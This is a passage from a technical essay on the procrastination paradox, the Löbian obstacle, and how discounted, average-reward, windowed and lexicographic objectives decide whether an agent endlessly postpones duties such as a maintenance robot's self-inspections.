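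The agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or have a sound argument that someone will press it later. It concludes that someone will press the button either way, so it can safely wait. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Unlike the wine problem, this one has an optimal policy, which is to press the button now.

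They make the reasoning exact with an agent that departs from a default action only if it has a proof, in some formal theory T, that the alternative is at least as good. Here the default is to press the button, which is worth 1. The successor uses the same theory, and T includes a trust schema. For every formula φ,

T ⊢ ∀n (□φ(n) → φ(n)),

where ⊢ means "proves" and □φ(n) means "T proves φ(n)". In words, T proves that whatever T proves is true. The argument then has four steps.

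1. From the successor's program, T proves that the successor will either press the button or have a proof in T that its action is at least as good as pressing.
2. By the trust schema, T proves that if the successor has such a proof, its action really is at least as good as pressing. So T proves this of the successor's action in both cases.
3. Waiting now is worth exactly as much as the successor's action. T therefore proves that waiting now is at least as good as pressing now.
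4. This is the proof that the agent needs in order to wait, so it waits. Its successor is in the same position and does the same.

The error is in the trust schema. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ, so a theory that contains the schema for every φ proves everything. When φ is 0 = 1, the schema states that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T can prove this only if T is inconsistent.

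Without the schema, the argument stops at step 2. If the agent uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, it can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. But for the same reason, it can't approve a harmless change to its own program if its successor would still rely on ZFC proofs. This is the Löbian obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that delegation is demanding because the first agent must affirm in advance that any judgement the second might make is correct, rather than check one particular judgement. One way to avoid this requirement is to let the second agent prove theorems but take no actions.

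The obstacle also arises outside set theory. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in the same way when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem. Fallenstein and Soares also report that a system based on probabilities instead of proofs has almost the same paradox.

### Which goals successors can safely share

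Each agent could instead use a weaker theory than its predecessor did. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom schema that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that starts with T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, and so on down to T₀. It can put off pressing the button at most seven times before it has only ZFC left. Like committing to a date, this limits the delay, but it also limits the agent to seven changes of its own program.

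An infinite sequence of theories, each proving the soundness of the next, would remove the limit. But *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that if the theories in such a sequence extend ordinary arithmetic, all of them have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2, 3 and so on). In such a model, the statement "someone presses the button at step n, for some n" can be true because n is one of the extra numbers, although nobody presses it at any ordinary step.

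Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, shows that a weaker kind of trust can continue indefinitely. His theory Tₙ is ordinary arithmetic plus an axiom stating that if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, a simple calculation confirms the condition for any particular n, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

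Consistency is enough for goals of the form "at every time t, the world has not been destroyed", where a computer could check the claim for each t. If such a statement were false, it would fail at some t, and Tₙ₊₁ could confirm the failure by calculation. A proof of the statement in Tₙ₊₁ would then make Tₙ₊₁ inconsistent, so an agent that uses Tₙ can trust its successor's proofs of such statements.

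"Someone eventually presses the button" doesn't have this form. However long the button has gone unpressed, someone may still press it later, so no finite record can refute the statement. Adding a deadline, as in "Someone presses the button by step 1,000", gives the statement the right form, because a record of the first 1,000 steps settles it.

Fallenstein and Soares rewrite a comparison of two discounted totals as a series of finite checks. This works because rewards after a given step can add no more than the remaining discount weight. A long-run average has no such bound, because at every step it depends only on the rewards still to come.

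### The nearest demonstration

None of these works shows a trained system postponing without lowering its average reward. Hutter's agents and those of Fallenstein and Soares are mathematical constructions. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) comes closest, with a working program that procrastinates. The program uses AIXIjs, a software platform for experiments with agents related to AIXI, but its agent plans in an environment it already knows.

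The agent procrastinates under hyperbolic discounting, which reduces the weight of a reward steeply over the first few steps of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose a reward delayed by d days has weight 1/(1+d), and a chore gives a reward of −10 on the day the agent does it and 18 the day after. Doing it today is worth −10 + 18/2 = −1, while doing it tomorrow is worth −10/2 + 18/3 = 1. The agent therefore plans to do the chore tomorrow, and it makes the same plan every day.

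Schwarz's *Rational procrastination* describes a familiar kind of human procrastination. Its Professor Procrastinate puts off an important phone call to play a computer game because he values present pleasure more than future pleasure. An average-reward agent can postpone the call without this bias towards the present.

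## Writing long-run objectives that can be met

A goal with no deadline, such as "someone eventually presses the button", lets an agent keep waiting. We can compare several ways to rewrite such goals, using a maintenance robot as an example.

At each step the robot either works, for a reward of 1, or inspects itself, for a reward of 0. Its operator asks for the highest possible average reward and infinitely many inspections. Inspecting at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on is optimal, with an average reward of 1. But the gaps between inspections keep growing, and the longest in the first million steps is 1,998 working steps.

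| Objective | Best average output | Longest gap, in working steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, infinitely many inspections | 1 | no limit |
| Discounted output, infinitely many inspections | no best policy | – |
| Output over 1,000 steps, at least 10 inspections | 0.99 | up to 990 |
| Average output, inspections at 1% of steps or more | 0.99 | no limit |
| Average output, an inspection in every window of 100 steps | 0.99 | 99 |

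### Discount factors and end dates

Suppose the robot starts with a fault that lowers its output to 0.98 per step until its first inspection. A robot that maximizes average reward can repair the fault at any time, because its average is 1 whenever it does so. Under discounting, leaving the fault alone scores 0.98 and repairing it at once scores β, so the robot repairs it immediately if β is above 0.98 and never if β is below that.

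A discount factor makes timing matter, but the operator has to know the smallest loss that matters. With β = 0.99, the robot would never repair a fault that reduces the reward by 0.005 per step.

Discounting makes the original objective worse, because the average-reward version had an optimal policy and the discounted version has none. If β = 0.99, an inspection at step 1,000 lowers the score by only 0.0000004, and a later inspection lowers it by even less. The robot can get arbitrarily close to a score of 1 by postponing all its inspections, but it can reach 1 only by giving them up.

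*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which a discounting agent never reaches its goal. The agent can either reach the goal in five moves that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or stay at the start forever at a cost of 1 per move. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, the discounted cost is 11.4 for going to the goal and 10 for staying, so the agent stays. It goes to the goal only if β is above about 0.916. For problems with a goal, the paper's simpler remedy is to let the agent terminate there, after which it incurs no further cost.

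A fixed end date also makes the best action depend on the time left as well as the state. With k steps left, the faulty robot can produce k − 1 units if it inspects itself now and 0.98k if it doesn't, so a repair is worthwhile only if more than 50 steps remain. Dewanto and Gallagher compare this dependence on time to basketball, where a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the final seconds. An end date doesn't space out the duties either. A robot that must do ten inspections in 1,000 steps can leave them all to the last ten.

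If a run stops with probability 1 − β after each step, its expected total reward equals the discounted total. A 1% chance of shutdown at each step has the same effect as discounting with β = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher note that this model may be inaccurate if the chance of termination depends on the state or the action. It probably does for a robot that breaks down when it skips inspections.

### Frequencies and windows

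The operator can replace "infinitely often" with a minimum frequency, for example by requiring inspections at at least 1% of all steps in the long run. The best average output is then 0.99, so the requirement reduces it by 0.01 per step.

A long-run frequency still doesn't limit the gaps between inspections. The robot could work for 99 steps and inspect itself once, then work for 198 steps and inspect itself twice, and so on. Its inspection rate tends to 1%, but each gap is 99 steps longer than the one before. A robot that inspects itself with probability 0.01 at each step also meets the requirement. Its gaps average 99 steps, but we can expect the longest in a million steps to be about 970.

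A window requirement applies to every stretch of a fixed length. If every 100 consecutive steps must include an inspection, the robot can work for at most 99 steps between inspections. It only has to count the steps since its last inspection. Adding this count to the state, and making "work" unavailable once the count reaches 99, gives an ordinary finite MDP, so an optimal deterministic stationary policy exists.

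Window constraints are less suitable for output. Requiring an average output of at least 0.98 in every window of 100 steps rules out a ten-step overhaul, even one that happens once in 10,000 steps and lowers the long-run average by only 0.001.

Chance can also make a window requirement impossible to meet. If each working step independently produces nothing with probability 0.01, about 8% of windows contain three or more such failures even if the robot never stops working, so a violation is certain over an endless run. The operator would have to limit how often windows may fall short, which is again a long-run frequency.

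### Near-optimal targets and finite models

Another option is to accept any policy within ε of the value. Such a policy always exists. Inspecting at every hundredth step achieves an average output of at least 0.99 with infinitely many inspections, and it requires only finite memory. But inspecting at the square-numbered steps also meets this target, so a tolerance allows regular inspections without requiring them.

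Accepting nearly optimal policies can also make a goal easier to express as a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions in each, so there are four deterministic stationary policies. The designer wants to allow three of them and exclude the fourth. Any reward function that makes those three optimal also makes the fourth optimal, but some reward function makes all three nearly optimal and better than the fourth.

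A cap on the number of states or actions guarantees an optimal policy under an ordinary average, but the result may depend entirely on the cap. If the stopping problem has 1,000 states, the agent stops in the last one and averages 0.999. If it has a million states, the agent also stops in the last one.

In Ross's gambling problem, the value is 1 without a limit on the height and 2 with any limit, because a limit stops the risk per gamble from shrinking towards zero. Raising the limit doesn't bring the value closer to 1, so a larger finite model isn't always a better approximation to an infinite one.

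A finite model doesn't prevent deferral either. The maintenance robot has only one state and two actions, and its inspections become rarer because of how the duty is worded.

### Ranking policies with equal averages

We can keep the average as the main criterion and use a second criterion to break ties. The bias of a policy with average reward g is the limit of

expected total reward over n steps − ng

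as n grows, if this limit exists. A policy is bias optimal if it has the highest bias among the average-optimal policies.

If the faulty robot inspects itself once, at step n, its bias is −1 − 0.02(n − 1). This is −1 for an immediate repair and −21 for a repair at step 1,001. Bias optimality therefore requires an immediate repair, and would even if the fault reduced the reward by only a millionth of a unit per step.

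Overtaking optimality compares total rewards directly. A policy is overtaking optimal if its expected total reward eventually stays at least as high as that of any other policy, to within an arbitrarily small margin. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a policy with a higher average reward than another eventually has a permanently higher total, as does a policy with an equal average and a higher bias.

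Neither criterion helps when a robot must inspect itself infinitely often. In the first million steps, the robot loses 1,000 units of reward if it inspects itself at the square-numbered steps, 100 at the cubes and 20 at the powers of two. All three schedules have an average reward of 1, but each eventually overtakes the one before. Under any schedule, the robot could skip every second inspection and get further and further ahead, so no schedule is overtaking optimal.

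Some policies aren't comparable. Suppose one robot repeats the pattern work, inspect, inspect, work, while another repeats inspect, work, work, inspect. The first is ahead after one step, the second after three, the first again after five, and they keep alternating forever.

The bias can also fail to distinguish policies that collect the same total reward at different times. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example in which two policies each collect a total reward of 2 and then nothing more. They have the same average and bias, but one collects its reward sooner. Veinott's sequence of increasingly selective criteria, which begins with the average and the bias, separates them at the next level. In finite models, the sequence ends with Blackwell optimality.

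### What a learning agent finds

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy through experience, usually without knowing the transition probabilities. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) traces the first average-reward method of this kind to Schwartz in 1993. The paper's argument covers finite models and stationary policies, the usual setting for such methods.

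Average-reward methods also need an assumption about which states the agent can reach, usually that the model is weakly communicating. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some stationary policy, except for states that it eventually leaves for good under every stationary policy. The best average is then the same from every starting state, so an agent can try a bad action without permanently lowering the average it can achieve. In the stopping problem, by contrast, an agent can learn the reward for stopping only by stopping, and then it can't use what it has learned.

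If the value needs memory, a search among stationary policies can fail in several ways. Suppose we try to teach the maintenance robot to inspect itself by paying a bonus b for each inspection. If it inspects itself with probability p at each step, its average reward is

1 − p + pb.

The best p is 0 when b < 1 and 1 when b > 1, and every p is equally good when b = 1, so no bonus makes an inspection rate of 1% the unique best choice. The robot has to see how long it has gone without an inspection, so the designer must add that number to the state.

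In Ross's parking example, a learner can always lower its average cost by parking in a higher state, but the improvements soon become hard to detect. Moving from state 10 to state 11 lowers the cost by about 0.0001, and the learner reaches state 11 on only one trip in 2,048. If it keeps raising its parking state, its policy converges to "never park", which has a cost of 1/2 rather than 1/3.

In the gambling problem, every stationary policy has the same true average cost, but some can look better than others in a learner's experience. For example, a policy that always gambles at height 997 will probably look almost optimal in any trial much shorter than two billion steps.

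Average reward has an optimal policy among those an agent can represent if the set of those policies is compact and the average is continuous on it. Naik and colleagues claim that such a policy always exists. They argue that an average gives each policy a single number, so we can compare any two policies. But comparability doesn't guarantee a maximum. Many learning systems use a formula that gives every action a positive probability. A robot that uses such a formula and is rewarded only for output can work with probability 0.99 or 0.9999 but never 1, so no policy it can represent is optimal.

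Another problem with countably many states is that a learner has seen only finitely many of them at any time. In the climbing problem, an agent that has explored the first thousand states can't tell from its observations whether costs keep falling after that. It needs an assumption about the remaining states, such as the existence conditions for queues. In the earlier queue, slow service keeps the average queue length finite. A learner that knows this can try other service rules while the queue is short and return to slow service when it gets long.

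### Discounting or averaging for endless tasks

Naik and colleagues argue that discounting is the wrong objective for a task that never ends. For a fixed β, an optimal policy has the highest discounted score from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can represent every stationary policy. A large system usually can't, and then one policy may be better from some states and worse from others. To choose between them, we have to decide how much to weight each state.

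If we weight only the starting state, the early part of the run counts too much, and the agent may never return to that state. If we instead weight each state by the share of time the agent spends there, the score doesn't depend on the discount factor β. Suppose the rewards alternate between 1 and 0. With β = 0.9, the discounted score is 0.526 just before a 1 and 0.474 just before a 0. The agent spends half its time in each state, so the weighted score is 0.5, the same as the average reward, and it is 0.5 for every other β too.

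Standard learning methods pick the action with the highest discounted score in the current state instead of maximising this weighted score, so their choices still depend on β. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent picks the worse of two loops if β is below about 0.803.

In a finite problem, a high enough β avoids such mistakes, but Naik and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know. Many algorithms also become unstable as β approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher add that β can be too close to 1 for the computer's numerical precision. The computer may then find an average-optimal or bias-optimal policy but miss the finer distinctions that Blackwell optimality requires. In infinite problems, raising β may not help, as Ross's counterexample shows.

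Dewanto and Gallagher also describe practical advantages of discounting. Each round of the standard calculation shrinks the largest error in the estimated values by at least a factor β, so the estimates converge from any starting point. The same basic method may not converge for averages. Discounted methods also work without any assumption about which states the agent can reach, and they can ignore the distant future.

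Hutter rejects an infinite average because it permits endless delay, and a fixed discount factor β because the agent then never looks further ahead. With β = 0.99, half of the remaining weight always falls on the next 69 steps. He recommends giving step k a weight of 1/k². With the almost identical weights 1/(k(k+1)), half of the remaining weight at step k falls on the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older.

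With these weights, if a fault lowers the robot's reward by 0.02 per step, the robot repairs it at step 98 or 99, which are equally good. If a fault lowers its reward by 0.0001 per step, it repairs it at about step 20,000, whereas a robot with β = 0.99 would never repair it. The disadvantage is that the robot's choices now depend on its age. It would postpone repairing the larger fault at step 10 but repair it immediately at step 1,000. It therefore needs a clock, even though a stationary policy can solve this problem under the average-reward objective.

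Hutter also proves that, as the agent gets older, the average reward and the discounted score of the remaining rewards converge to the same value if both limits exist. The theorem holds for any weights that never increase and have a finite sum. With β = 0.9, the alternating rewards have an average of 0.5, but the score of the remaining rewards keeps switching between 0.526 and 0.474. With weights of 1/(k(k+1)), the score converges to 0.5. For these weights, one limit exists exactly when the other does.

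This theorem compares two scores for the same stream of rewards. It doesn't show that the same policy maximises both, so we can't use it to decide which objective an agent should have.

### Which preferences a reward can express

Both sides of this dispute assume that a reward can express what the designer wants. This assumption is the reward hypothesis, under which any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may also depend on that step, can represent the preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

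- Completeness: the agent can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two prospects multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

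A pure average over infinite runs satisfies the completeness and transitivity axioms because it assigns every policy a numerical score. It also satisfies continuity, since the score changes continuously with the probabilities in a mixture.

Independence can fail if we average the expected rewards over time and then take the liminf. In the earlier coin example, each stream scores 1/3, so by independence tossing a fair coin between them should be no better than either one, but it scores 1/2. Independence holds if the averages converge, or if we take the liminf along each run before taking expectations.

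A long-run average satisfies temporal indifference only trivially. Adding a first step never changes the average, so the factor is 1 and the reward for every step would have to be 0. A pure average therefore does not rank one finite history above another.

Bowling and colleagues cover average reward differently, by comparing the expected totals of two policies and preferring the one that eventually stays ahead. This criterion agrees with the average whenever the policies' averages differ, but it also ranks an early repair above a late one, while the average alone ranks them equally. Their result is therefore closer to a defence of overtaking optimality than of the average alone.

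*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) proposes seven axioms, including a mild form of impatience. The axioms allow the discount factor to vary with the state and action, and sometimes exceed 1, as long as there is discounting in the long run. A pure average violates impatience because it gives no weight to what happens in any finite period.

If an operator wants an inspection at every hundredth step, the preferred action depends on the last 99 steps. This conflicts with memorylessness, an axiom from *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), under which adding the same first step to two prospects never reverses the preference between them. Adding a step counter to the state resolves the conflict.

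Abel and colleagues show that other simple goals also need a richer state. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and should inspect itself in exactly one of them, no matter which. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes inspecting in both rooms and inspecting in neither optimal. They also tested randomly generated tasks in small environments and found that some tasks had no suitable reward under nearly all the settings they tried.

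Objectives that require a minimum frequency violate the independence and continuity axioms, as Bowling and colleagues show for constrained objectives in general. Suppose the operator wants to maximize expected output while keeping the expected inspection rate at 1% or higher.

| Policy | Output | Inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never inspect | 1 | 0 |
| Inspect at every 100th step | 0.99 | 1% |
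| Inspect at every 50th step | 0.98 | 2% |

Inspecting at every 100th step is better than never inspecting, because never inspecting breaks the rule. But if we mix each policy equally with inspecting at every 50th step, the preference reverses, which violates independence. The mixture that includes never inspecting has an expected inspection rate of 1%, so it is allowed, and its expected output is 0.99, compared with 0.985 for the other mixture.

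Continuity also fails. Of the three policies, inspecting at every 100th step is the best and never inspecting is the worst. Any mixture of these two has an inspection rate below 1% and breaks the rule, so none is exactly as good as inspecting at every 50th step.

In the example, an operator with many robots could also satisfy a rule about expected frequencies by never inspecting half of them. To prevent this, the requirement has to apply to each run separately.

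The operator may also want inspections to take absolute priority over output. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that can't be measured on a common scale. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop continuity but keep completeness, transitivity and independence. By a theorem of Hausner, we can then describe preferences with a list of scores in order of priority, where a lower-priority score matters only if all the scores above it are equal. In their main example, even the smallest chance of an unsafe outcome outweighs any gain in reward.

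The result depends on how the operator words the first priority. If the priority is to maximise the inspection rate, the robot inspects itself at every step and produces nothing. If the priority is to inspect infinitely often, the robot can again let the gaps between inspections grow without limit. If the priority is to inspect at least once every 100 steps, the best average output is 0.99.
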